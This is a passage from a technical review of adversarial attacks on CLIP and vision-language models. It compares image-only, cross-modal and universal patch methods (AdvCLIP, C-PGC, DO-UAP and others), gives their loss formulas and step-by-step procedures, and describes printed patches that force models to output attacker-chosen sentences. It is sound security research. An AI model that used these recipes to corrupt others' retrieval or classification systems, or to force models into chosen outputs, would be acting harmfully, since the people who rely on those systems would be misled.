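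Chen, Zou and colleagues attribute most of the gain to dropping the third stage, but their results support this for only one of three attacks. Restoring the stage lowered the text-retrieval rate from 74.7% to 64.9% in their main attack. When they built the same components into two other attacks, restoring the stage changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in one of them the three-stage version was slightly better.

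### Leaving the text out

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacks only the image encoder of a vision-language model. The attack maximises the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original images, using no caption, question or answer. Unlike cosine similarity, this difference also depends on the vectors' lengths.

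The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images and four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters, so attacking it alone takes much less computation than attacking the whole model. On Qwen, computing an altered image took about 100 seconds, whereas an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

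The smallest budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 13/255. Each model described the original and the altered image in one sentence, and the untargeted attack counted as successful if a small language model judged that the two sentences differed in their main idea, object or action. It succeeded for 93.0% of images on Phi, 93.7% on Qwen, and 99.8% on both Granite and FastVLM. A targeted version, which tried to produce the description of a randomly chosen second image, succeeded far less often, for 41.2% of images on Granite, 26.4% on FastVLM, 9.2% on Qwen and 2.0% on Phi.

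The high figures may overstate the attack's effect, because two descriptions of the same picture can emphasise different things. Zini and colleagues give no rate for random noise of the same size, which would show how often the judge finds a difference without the attack. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 hardly changed the untargeted rates, and the team concludes that the attack already saturates at 0.05. Another possible explanation is that many colour values never reached the larger limit, because the published procedure moves each value in proportion to its gradient rather than by a fixed step.

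### Three objectives with the same budget

The attacks so far move an image away from its text, away from its original vector, or both. For classification, an attacker can also compare the correct class with all the others. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, set out formulas for all three. In the notation used earlier, with $s_k$ for the cosine between the altered image and the text of class $k$, and $y$ for the correct class:

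| The image moves away from | Quantity the attack raises | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| its paired text | $-\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_y))$ | the correct text |
| the clean image | $-\cos(f(x+\delta),\,f(x))$ | nothing beyond the image and the encoder |
| the correct class among several | $-\log\dfrac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$ | the correct class and the list of classes |

Geometrically, the class objective should waste the least movement in zero-shot classification, since only differences between classes count there. On an undefended CLIP model, the budgets in common use are too large to show this advantage. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a noise limit of 4/255 and 50 steps against a model that classified 63.9% of ImageNet correctly. Moving away from the text reduced accuracy to 0.0%, and moving away from the clean image reduced it to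 0.1%. With AutoAttack, a stronger set of gradient attacks, both reduced it to 0.0%. In a separate test with the same noise limit, the class objective also brought average accuracy to 0.0% in every group of data sets. Even at 1/255 and ten steps, it lowered the average over 16 data sets from 63.6% to 1.0%. Ranking the three objectives fairly would require budgets too small for complete success, but Wang and colleagues report only the class objective at 1/255.

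They do report a difference between the other two attacks when a defence tries to repair the images before CLIP classifies them. With their own defence, accuracy was 34.6% after the attack that moves the image away from the text and 42.4% after the one that moves it away from the clean image. The text-based attack was also stronger in their other five comparisons, across three defences and two ways of computing the noise. This evidence is indirect, since a defence may be better at removing one type of noise.

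Lu and colleagues' comparison uses a smaller budget and no defence. On CLIP's Vision Transformer, the rate rises from 79.8% with separate changes to 93.3% with Co-Attack, whose noise has the added cross-modal term. Knowing the text helps here too, but the test favours the cross-modal term. It measures whether the altered image still matches texts including the altered caption, which is close to what that term optimises.

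An attacker who doesn't know the task has more reason to use the image-only term. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) compared it with attacks designed for one task. They scaled all the noise to the same signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, a typical change of about 2.5 out of 255 per colour value. They first subtracted the mean image vector, because some encoders place all their vectors to one side of the origin, which makes raw cosines hard to interpret.

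The main test used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, with one small network on top for classification and another for segmentation, which labels every pixel. An attack aimed at the correct class reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.0%. The image-only attack reduced it to 7.9% when it moved the single vector that summarises the image, and to 0.1% when it moved the vectors of the image patches.

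The attack on segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%, so noise made for one task can be much weaker on another. The patch version of the image-only attack, which ignores the task, reduced performance on both. At this noise level, it lowered the segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 81.4 to 11.6, almost as low as the 9.2 reached by the attack designed for segmentation.

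Pulfer and colleagues also ran the image-only attack on CLIP. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, fell from 56.0% to 0.03%. On PaliGemma, a vision-language model, the attack lowered the CIDEr score for captions from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, perhaps because a model can often guess the answer with little information from the image.

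The image-only term also avoids the dependence on wording that Zhang and colleagues found in noise computed against a single template.

The budget is the same within each of these comparisons but differs between them. Zini and colleagues allowed more than six times as much noise as the test of noise alone against CLIP, and they counted changed descriptions rather than failed searches. The difference between their 99.8% and the 70.9% for CLIP therefore does not show that vision-language models are more fragile.

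### What full access can and cannot show

A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. On ALBEF, changing the image and text separately succeeded 65.7% of the time, while SGA succeeded 97.2% of the time under the same limits on image noise and word changes. The lower rate was therefore due as much to the weaker attack method as to the model's robustness.

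Such changes are also rare among those the budget allows. Nie and colleagues added random noise of up to 4/255 to images and found that CLIP's vectors barely moved. Pulfer and colleagues found that the DINOv2 classifier was still 95.8% accurate after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% accurate after blurring. The near-total failures above therefore show the worst that someone with the model's parameters could do, not how often a camera or a poor connection would cause an error.

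An attack's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success rate on another. Lu and colleagues used SGA to alter images and captions against ALBEF, and the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time on ALBEF but 33.4% on CLIP's Vision Transformer. In the same transfer to CLIP, an attack that changed one word and no pixels succeeded 29.3% of the time, and one that only added noise to the images succeeded 9.0% of the time, so the text changes may account for most of the success on CLIP.

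The noise can fail even on a retrained version of the same model. Pulfer and colleagues computed noise on the public DINOv2 encoder, which reduced classification accuracy to 0.2%. With that noise, accuracy was 10.4% when they had adapted the encoder with a few additional parameters, but 92.4% when they had retrained all of it. They also report that the noise stops working when the image is resized or flipped. None of these success rates measure whether noise made for one picture would affect another.

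## Experiments with one patch for every image

Noise computed for one image has little effect on others. Zhou and colleagues applied one Co-Attack perturbation to all the images in Pascal-Sentence, a collection of captioned photographs, and ran searches with CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. Mean average precision fell by 14.5 points for image queries and 5.0 points for text queries. Their own patch, AdvCLIP, lowered the same scores by 66.0 and 65.5 points because they had computed it to work on any image.

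### How AdvCLIP computes its patch

AdvCLIP's generator turns a fixed block of random numbers into a patch. The input never changes, so the finished generator always produces the same patch. At each training step, the program pastes the current patch into 16 images, computes their vectors with CLIP, and adjusts the generator to lower a sum of four losses:

$$L = 10\,L_{adv} + 5\,L_{tpd} + L_q + L_{gan}$$

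$L_{adv}$ moves each patched image $\tilde x_i$ away from its clean version $x_i$ and its text $t_i$:

$$L_{adv}=\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(\tilde x_i),f(x_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(f(\tilde x_i),f(x_j))/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(\tilde x_i),g(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(f(\tilde x_i),g(t_j))/\tau}}$$

Both parts are contrastive, with fractions like those in CLIP's training loss. Lowering the first fraction makes the patched image resemble other images more than its original, and lowering the second makes it match other texts better than its own.

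$L_{tpd}$ changes which samples are neighbours. For each sample $j$, AdvCLIP gives every other sample $i$ a probability of being its neighbour:

$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)}$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity, and $\rho_j$ is the distance from $j$ to its nearest neighbour. Suppose three other photos are at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from a dog photo. The numerators are 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2, and the probabilities are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24. If the patch reverses the order of the distances, the probabilities become 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41. The cross-entropy, which measures how badly the new probabilities predict the old ones, rises from 1.08 to 1.16.

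With $G$ for the whole graph of such probabilities and $CE$ for the cross-entropy, the loss is

$$L_{tpd}=-\big[CE(G(x),G(\tilde x))+CE(G(t),G(\tilde x))\big]$$

To improve the first part of this loss, the patch has to move different images differently. Rotating every image vector in the same way would leave all distances between the images unchanged.

The last two losses keep the change small. $L_q$ is the length of the difference between the patched and clean images, and $L_{gan}$ comes from a discriminator, another network that learns to tell patched images from clean ones.

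### Five encoders and eight datasets

Zhou and colleagues trained patches using only the CLIP encoder and four collections of images with texts (NUS-WIDE, Pascal-Sentence, Wikipedia and XmediaNet), then tested each patch on all four. For classification, they added four image collections (ImageNet, CIFAR10, STL10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB). Each model they attacked was a frozen CLIP encoder with a small layer on top that a user had trained.

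In the most quoted result, a patch trained on NUS-WIDE and tested on Pascal-Sentence with the ResNet50 encoder lowered mean average precision by 67.0 points for image queries and 58.5 for text queries. An adversarial patch made with a method designed for image classifiers lowered the scores by 30.0 and 20.5 points. Five types of universal or pre-trained noise lowered them by at most 8.0 points.

The encoders differ widely. In the table, ViT stands for Vision Transformer, B and L stand for the base and large sizes, and the last number is the side length, in pixels, of the squares the encoder cuts an image into. All figures are drops in mean average precision, in points. The last two columns are averages over both query types and all four collections.

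| CLIP encoder | NUS-WIDE patch on Pascal, image queries | NUS-WIDE patch on Pascal, text queries | NUS-WIDE patch, all four | Wikipedia patch, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 47.7 | 27.0 |
| ResNet101 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 30.5 | 18.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 52.0 | 43.0 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.0 | 19.5 | 27.0 | 51.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Transformers are more vulnerable than ResNets. That holds for ViT-B/16, but ViT-L/14 is the least affected encoder with one patch and the second most affected with the other. A small effect may therefore be due to a poorly trained patch rather than a robust encoder.

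A patch trained on the dataset it attacks can be weaker than one trained on another dataset. On Pascal-Sentence with ResNet50, a patch trained on Pascal-Sentence lowered the scores by 36.0 and 26.0 points, about half as much as the patch trained on NUS-WIDE. Zhou and colleagues found that larger training collections tended to give stronger patches.

The score often falls less for text queries than for image queries. With ViT-L/14, and with NUS-WIDE used for both training and testing, it fell by 45.5 points for image queries and by 5.3 for text queries. This is probably because the patch shifts all the images in a similar way, although the neighbour loss should work against this.

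The NUS-WIDE patch lowered ImageNet classification accuracy by an average of 72.1 points across the five encoders. On STL10, the average drop was 57.9 points, but individual drops ranged from 11.6 with ResNet101 to 95.6 with ViT-B/16.

### The ablation

Zhou and colleagues also trained patches without $L_{adv}$, without $L_{tpd}$ and without either, using ResNet50 and NUS-WIDE. They report that $L_{adv}$ alone gives a poor attack and that using both losses gives the best results. Their description of the results chart is confusing because they define "Adv_only" as the variant without $L_{adv}$.

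The experiment is evidence that the neighbour loss helps, but it can't show whether the attack needs the texts. $L_{adv}$ and $L_{tpd}$ each have an image part and a text part, and every variant kept or removed both parts of a loss together. The comparison with the ordinary patch can't show this either, because AdvCLIP differs from that patch in its generator and neighbour loss as well as its use of text.

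### Three defence trials

The first defence adds Gaussian noise to every image before CLIP processes it. Stronger noise made retrieval considerably worse and reduced the patch's effect only slightly. In the second, Zhou and colleagues pruned parameters from the ResNet50 encoder, hoping to break the patterns the patch relies on. They found no level of pruning that both stopped the attack and preserved normal accuracy.

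The third defence is adversarial training, which teaches a model to give correct answers on altered inputs. Zhou and colleagues added noise to the samples while training the user's layer, then applied the NUS-WIDE patch to four of the encoders. In 17 of 32 comparisons, the score fell further than it had without the defence. On Pascal-Sentence with ViT-B/16, the drops were 77.0 and 75.5 points with the defence, compared with 66.0 and 65.5 without it.

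This is a weak test of adversarial training, because the encoder $f$ stays frozen. If $h$ is the user's layer, the model's output for a patched image is $h(f(\tilde x))$, and training $h$ doesn't change $f(\tilde x)$. If the patch moves the vectors for a dog and a bus to almost the same place, no choice of $h$ can reliably tell them apart. Something close to this happens with AdvEncoder, an image-only attack by the same group. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes plots in which the vectors of the altered images cluster together, away from those of the normal images.

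The noise used in training is a second weakness, because noise over the whole image may not move the vectors in the same direction as a patch in the corner. The layer may therefore never be trained on vectors from the region the patch moves them to. A stronger test would train the encoder as well as the layer, on perturbations recomputed as the model changes.

A year later, members of the group made the first of these objections in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024). They point out that training only the last layer leaves most of the network frozen and known to the attacker. In their tests on traffic signs, two universal attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average after such training. They then fine-tuned the encoder too, with a small learning rate to preserve what it had learned, and corrupted the images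 before classification. The resulting model recognised more than 90% of the traffic signs that carried an AdvEncoder patch.

The encoder was a ResNet18 trained on images alone, so the result may not hold for CLIP. The attacker had also computed the patch on the public encoder, not the retrained one.

### A patch built from decision boundaries

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, compute a universal patch without a generator. They treat each text as a class. The shortest step from the image to the decision boundary between the right text $y$ and a wrong text $l$ is

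$$r=\frac{s_y-s_l}{\|\nabla s_l-\nabla s_y\|^2}\,(\nabla s_l-\nabla s_y)$$

where $s_y$ and $s_l$ are the similarities to the two texts.

The earlier example in three dimensions had an image at (0.8, 0.6, 0), the right text at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a wrong text at (0, 0.6, 0.8). The image's similarity is 0.48 to the right text and 0.36 to the wrong one, and the gradients of these similarities differ by (−0.6, 0.6, 0). The step is therefore (−0.1, 0.1, 0), which moves the image to (0.7, 0.7, 0), where both similarities are 0.42. Going 2% further ranks the wrong text first. The image follows the same 8° route under a contrastive objective.

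In a real model the attacker changes pixels, and the encoder bends the boundary, so one step is only an approximation. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Take an image and find the ten wrong texts most similar to it.
2. Compute steps that move the image across the boundaries with all ten, so that no correct text remains in the top ten.
3. Add the result to the shared patch and continue with the next image.

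A second version attacks image retrieval. It leaves the text unchanged and alters the patched candidate images until ten wrong images rank above the correct one.

Zheng and colleagues computed their patches from 1,000 Flickr30K images, with the same 3% area and corner as AdvCLIP. Fifty passes over the images took about 18 hours on one graphics card. They trained AdvCLIP on the same images for comparison and put the patches on every test image, so in image retrieval all the candidates carried one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that remained:

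| Test | No patch | AdvCLIP | Boundary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, text retrieval, ViT-B/32 | 78.6 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Flickr30K, image retrieval, ViT-B/32 | 58.8 | 25.7 | 3.7 |
| MSCOCO, text retrieval, ViT-B/32 | 50.2 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| MSCOCO, image retrieval, ViT-B/32 | 30.5 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot, ViT-B/16 | 62.4 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, zero-shot, ViT-B/16 | 90.1 | 81.9 | 10.7 |

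The retrieval rows show recall at 1. The boundary patch was stronger in every row, including the datasets it was not computed on. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance for ten classes, while AdvCLIP's patch had little effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a dataset with few classes has fewer boundaries to cross, so an image usually lies further from the nearest one.

The comparison may understate AdvCLIP's effectiveness, because its results depend on the training data and batch size, and 1,000 images may be a poor fit for it. Even so, the difference in image retrieval is consistent with AdvCLIP's own tables, in which the attack often did less damage with text queries.

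Zheng and colleagues also tested the two versions separately. On ViT-B/16, one version reduced recall at 1 for image retrieval from 62.1% without an attack to 25.9%, and the other reduced it to 0.08%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker result to all the images moving away from the texts together, which preserves the images' order. This is the common shift expected from the geometry. However, their main text and appendix use the versions' abbreviations in opposite ways, so it is uncertain which version produced which figure.

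The patches also worked on models with additional trained layers. For Pascal-Sentence with ViT-L/14, recall at 1 fell from 65.5% to 4.0% in text retrieval and from 68.0% to 2.0% in image retrieval. On NUS-WIDE with the same encoder, image retrieval fell less, from 61.2% to 48.6%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly a transfer attack, because they computed the patch on the same encoder.

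A test on BEiT3, a larger model that processes images and texts in one network, comes closer to measuring transfer between models, though it used two copies of the same pre-trained model. The team computed a patch on a copy fine-tuned for MSCOCO and tested it on a copy fine-tuned for Flickr30K. With patches computed from Flickr30K images, recall at 1 fell from 96.3% to 1.7% in text retrieval and from 86.1% to 11.6% in image retrieval.

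### From pasted to printed patches

Both teams pasted all their patches into image files, although an attacker could also print one. Pasting preserves every colour value and keeps the patch upright in the same corner. A printed patch loses some of its colours, appears at an angle and in changing light, and moves across the frame when the camera moves. Neither team designed its patches to withstand these changes, so the results above are evidence only about digital images.

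The main evidence on printed patches against vision-language models comes from a targeted attack. In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Chen and Hu try to make the model produce a sentence of the attacker's choice, usually "I don't know". Their attack has no cross-modal term. It sends the model up to 10,000 queries and measures the cosine similarity between two texts, the model's answer and the chosen sentence. Further losses make the patch blend in with the surrounding picture, so this is not one patch for every image in AdvCLIP's sense.

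To prepare the patch for being photographed, the program changes the lighting, rotates the patch by up to 30°, scales and bends it, and moves the background while computing it. Liu and colleagues then printed patches, pasted them onto real scenes and took 100 photographs. Averaged over classification, captioning and question answering, the four models answered exactly "I don't know" in 71.5% to 75.7% of cases, compared with 84.7% to 87.5% on digital MSCOCO images.

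The models produced the second target sentence, a wish to destroy the whole world, word for word in 69.9% to 71.3% of cases. A patch covering something important could explain why a model answers "I don't know", but it couldn't explain this sentence. A printed patch can therefore control what a vision-language model writes. The experiment doesn't show whether a patch that only moves image vectors away from their texts would still work when printed, and the team doesn't report the camera distances or angles for the photographs.

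*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted version of this approach. The attack covers one part of an image at a time to find where the model's answer changes most, then replaces those parts with noise until the answer no longer resembles the original. It again compares texts with texts, and it computes new patches for each image.

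The closest physical counterpart to AdvCLIP uses infrared cameras. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) computed one pattern of curved lines for all images of people. Their attack is untargeted and image-only, and it needs the image vectors but not the model's gradients. It moves the vectors out of the region in which clean images of people vary and, like AdvCLIP, disturbs the graph of neighbours. The search applies random changes in viewpoint, brightness and sensor noise, and bends the pattern as cloth would.

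The pattern stopped a CLIP ViT-L/14 model adapted to infrared from choosing "person" out of 80 categories in 94.3% of 300 digital images. Three earlier infrared patterns, adapted to the same test, did so in 19.3% to 22.7% of images, and a random arrangement of the same type of lines in only 5.3%, so the effect depends on the pattern and not just on covering part of the person. Without the neighbour loss, the rate fell to 68.3%, which supports Zhou and colleagues' use of such a loss.

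Hu and colleagues then filmed a person wearing the pattern, made of cold material, at distances of 6 to 13 metres. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of frames indoors and 74.0% outdoors. The videos lasted 80 to 90 seconds per scene and were sampled at three frames per second, giving at most about 270 frames each. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the percentages rest on far fewer independent observations than frames. Infrared images also have little colour or texture, so the result may not hold for ordinary photographs. *InfraPatch* (2026), a targeted attack on similar models, is digital only and expressly makes no claim that its patch would work as a physical object.

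Success rates again differed greatly between encoders. A patch computed and tested on Meta-CLIP, which has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as the CLIP model but different training data, succeeded in only 34.3% of digital cases. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the spread in AdvCLIP's results either.

Hu and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which AdvCLIP did not. They added parameters to the model and trained them on images carrying their pattern, which lowered the attack's success rate on digital images from 94.3% to 15.3%. When they recomputed the pattern against the retrained model, the rate rose to 78.0%.

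## Experiments that remove one part of the objective

AdvCLIP's ablation always removed the image and text parts of a loss together, so it couldn't show which part makes the attack effective. Two studies of universal noise, C-PGC and DO-UAP, come closer to showing this. C-PGC (Fang and colleagues) trains a generator that outputs the noise, while DO-UAP (Yang and colleagues) optimises the noise directly. Both attacks combine a cross-modal term with an image-only term, and both studies tested the attack with one term removed.

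Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are for Flickr30K with noise of up to 12/255. Each rate is the percentage of originally correct answers that become wrong under attack, measured by recall at 1.

### Contrastive learning in reverse

Fang and colleagues first adapted two older universal attacks to maximise the distance between an altered image and its captions. One was GAP (Generative Adversarial Perturbations), which also trains a generator. Both attacks were weak, especially on models other than the one used to compute the noise. The team reasoned that since contrastive training had matched images with texts, a reversed version of it should be good at breaking the match.

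C-PGC trains its generator in a loop:

1. The generator receives a fixed 3 × 3 block of random numbers and the average vector of the current image's captions, and outputs a noise pattern.
2. The program adds the pattern to the image and makes copies at five sizes, with some random noise.
3. From a random batch of other images' captions, it picks the set whose vectors lie farthest from the clean image's vector. These captions serve as false partners.
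4. It adjusts the generator so that the altered image moves towards the false partners and away from its own captions and its original vector.

The cross-modal term is contrastive:

$$L_{CL}=\log\frac{\sum_{i,j} e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{i,j} e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta),\,g(t_j))/\tau}+\sum_{i,k} e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta),\,g(t'_k))/\tau}}$$

Here $x_i$ are the copies of the image, $t_j$ its own captions, $t'_k$ the false partners, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If one copy has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.00 with a false partner, its own caption has 95% of the total. If the noise changes the cosines to 0.20 and 0.10, that share falls to 73%. As with other contrastive objectives, moving the image away from all texts equally does not help the attack.

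The image-only term is the negative distance between the altered and clean images, summed over all pairs of copies:

$$L_{Dis}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\|f(\tilde x_i)-f(x_j)\|$$

The caption vector in step 1 changes from image to image, but the published procedure still uses one universal pattern. It returns the last pattern the generator produced in training and applies it to every test image.

A second generator attacks the texts with mirrored losses. It outputs a vector, which the program converts into the nearest real word. In each caption, this word replaces the one whose removal would change the caption's vector most.

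### C-PGC without one of its terms

Fang and colleagues computed the noise on ALBEF and tested it on both ALBEF and TCL. The table gives the success rates for text retrieval. The last four rows come from their appendix, where they replaced the contrastive term with one that only increases the distance between an image and its captions.

| Objective | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and image-only terms | 90.13 | 62.11 |
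| Image-only term alone | 76.46 | 34.99 |
| Contrastive term alone | 79.54 | 56.52 |
| Plain cosine and image-only terms | 65.20 | 36.13 |
| Plain squared distance and image-only terms | 81.09 | 48.76 |
| Plain cosine alone | 57.55 | 37.06 |
| Plain squared distance alone | 12.02 | 14.39 |

On ALBEF, either of C-PGC's two terms alone is enough to cause most of the failures. On TCL, the contrastive term matters much more. Removing it lowers the failure rate by 27 percentage points, while removing the image-only term lowers it by less than 6.

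How the captions enter the objective also affects the result. Adding a plain squared-distance term to the image-only term raises the rate on ALBEF from 76.46% to 81.09%, but adding a plain cosine term lowers it to 65.20%. The choice of false partners matters too. With random captions in place of the farthest ones, C-PGC's rate on ALBEF was 61.87%, lower than with no contrastive term.

A rough calculation suggests why. For a single image, the contrastive gradient points from the image's own captions towards the false partners. A universal pattern has to follow the average of these directions over all images. If the partners are random, both they and the images' own captions average out to the mean of all captions, so the two nearly cancel. If the partners are the farthest captions, the two need not cancel, because a few unusual captions may be the farthest from many images. A plain cosine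 term uses no false partners, and its average direction leads away from what all captions have in common, which changes few rankings. The calculation assumes that the same noise moves all image vectors alike, which is only roughly true.

For vectors of length 1, lowering the cosine is equivalent to raising the squared distance, yet the table shows a 45-point difference between the two plain terms when each is used alone. Their order reverses when the image-only term is added. Either the program does not scale the vectors to length 1 for one of these losses, or training is very sensitive to the size of the loss. The appendix also gives 76.46% on ALBEF for the contrastive term alone, while the main text gives 79.54%. The appendix row seems to mix figures from two rows of the main table. The 27-point difference on TCL is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the ranking of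 the two terms on ALBEF is not reliable.

### DO-UAP and the size of its gain

DO-UAP has no generator. It starts with noise of zero and changes it by up to a tenth of the budget per step, making only two passes over 30,000 training images. The objective is

$$L = L_t + \alpha L_u$$

where $L_t$ is the attacked model's own training loss, which the attack raises, and $L_u$ moves the altered image away from the original. Yang and colleagues write $L_u$ with cosine similarity and then maximise it, which would pull the two images together, so they presumably mean the cosine distance.

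They argue from the modality gap that the cross-modal term alone is inadequate, and describe the image-only term as a necessity. Their test of this varies $\alpha$, apparently on CLIP's ViT-B/16:

| Weight $\alpha$ | Text retrieval | Image retrieval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.68 | 91.90 | 89.79 |
| 0.1 | 89.04 | 93.94 | 91.49 |
| 1 | 91.75 | 93.81 | 92.78 |
| 10 | 91.63 | 92.28 | 91.95 |

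Without $L_u$, the attack still succeeds 89.79% of the time. Adding the term raises the success rate by 3 points, a modest gain for a term described as necessary. The gain looks larger in relative terms, since the share of correct answers that withstand the attack falls by nearly 30%, from 10.2% to 7.2%.

Other settings in the same study have effects of similar size. Slightly brightening the training images raised the average from 92.78% to 94.36%, and adding random noise to them lowered it to 88.13%. Increasing the step from a tenth of the budget to half of it lowered the average by 3.4 points. A smaller budget would have left more room to measure the term's benefit, because the complete attack succeeds only 56.53% of the time in text retrieval at 4/255.

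Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes both parts of $L_u$: the image-only term and a the term that moves the altered caption away from the original. Some of the 3 points may therefore come from a more harmful word in the altered caption. Yang and colleagues didn't run the opposite test, with $L_u$ alone. Their closest setting was $\alpha = 10$, where the cross-modal term has little weight and the average is less than a point below the best.

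### Computing time

Yang and colleagues timed both attacks on an A100 graphics card and averaged over six models:

| Attack | Passes over the data | Hours | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | 40 | 134.19 | 88.53 | 90.52 |
| C-PGC | 2 | 6.71 | 83.74 | 85.66 |
| DO-UAP | 2 | 5.83 | 93.45 | 93.44 |

DO-UAP is reportedly 23 times faster than C-PGC. Nearly all of this speedup comes from making 2 passes instead of 40. With equal passes, C-PGC takes only 15% longer, so its generator adds little time. The better argument for direct optimisation is that DO-UAP has a higher success rate after the same number of passes, by about 10 points in text retrieval and 8 in image retrieval. On MSCOCO, its lead over C-PGC with 2 passes is smaller, at 3.5 and 5.3 points, and C-PGC with 40 passes does slightly better than DO-UAP.

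All of these experiments test the noise on the model used to compute it. They show how quickly each method finds a pattern that works on that model. Yang and colleagues leave transfer to other models for future work.

### Noise computed without any text

Neither study shows what universal noise from the image-only term does while the captions stay unchanged. Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, ran this test as a baseline for their own attack, ETU. One version moves the altered image away from the original only. The other also moves it away from its caption, with a plain cross-modal term. Both alter only the image. Each cell gives the success rate for text retrieval, then for image retrieval:

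| Noise computed on | Tested on | Image-only term | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | the same model | 91.9 / 91.1 | 92.0 / 94.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet50 | 32.8 / 43.8 | 42.5 / 48.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ALBEF | 6.4 / 11.3 | 8.9 / 13.5 |
| ALBEF | the same model | 79.4 / 85.9 | 82.3 / 87.4 |
| ALBEF | TCL | 20.8 / 22.4 | 25.3 / 27.0 |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.4 / 13.1 | 7.1 / 12.6 |
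| TCL | ALBEF | 21.6 / 22.6 | 17.5 / 21.8 |

An attacker with full access hardly needs the captions. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, leaving them out lowers the attack's success rate by 0.1 points in text retrieval and 3.7 in image retrieval. Zhang, Huang and Bai computed the noise on the test images, which inflates the success rates both with and without captions. On MSCOCO images, which they had not used to compute the noise, both versions succeeded 95.5% of the time in text retrieval.

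The cross-modal term had a less consistent effect on transfer to other models. It increased success in all 12 comparisons when the noise came from CLIP's ViT-B/16, but reduced it in 10 of 12 when the noise came from TCL. Zhang, Huang and Bai conclude from the CLIP results that an attack has to consider both modalities, but their TCL results don't support this.

When noise computed on ALBEF is tested on TCL, the gain in text retrieval is 4.5 points, compared with 27 for C-PGC. This test uses a plain cross-modal term, so the difference is consistent with C-PGC benefiting from its contrastive form and false partners, not just from using the captions. In *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues attribute weak transfer partly to objectives that treat images and texts symmetrically, such as the mirrored losses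 of C-PGC and DO-UAP. X-Transfer, which uses only an image term for untargeted attacks, outperformed both C-PGC and ETU on nine CLIP encoders in tests by Huang and colleagues, although it also uses different surrogate models.

### The replaced word

C-PGC and DO-UAP change every caption as well as every image. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the query is a photo of a man in an orange hat, and all five captions that CLIP retrieves contain the word "biennial". One describes a Japanese man who "biennial a flute". The attack puts this word into every caption in the collection, so its presence in the top five doesn't show that the noise moved the photo towards it. A word that all captions share should have little effect on their ranking. The harm comes mainly from losing the word that "biennial" replaces. In another caption, it replaces "pink" in the description of a girl's dress, so a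 search can no longer use the colour.

*Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports results for BERT-Attack, which replaces one word per caption and leaves the image unchanged. On CLIP's Vision Transformer, it makes 27% to 30% of text retrievals and 37% to 44% of image retrievals fail. On ALBEF, it makes 9% to 12% of text retrievals and 23% to 27% of image retrievals fail.

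These figures help interpret C-PGC's removal experiments. On ALBEF, the success rate for text retrieval ranges from 12.02% with the weakest objective, which does about as much harm as replacing one word, to 90.13% with the strongest, so most of the damage there must come from the noise. When the team tested the same attacks on CLIP's Vision Transformer, the weakest objective still reached 37.32% and the complete one only 43.10%. The noise can account for little of that success, so the removals on CLIP provide almost no evidence about which term matters.

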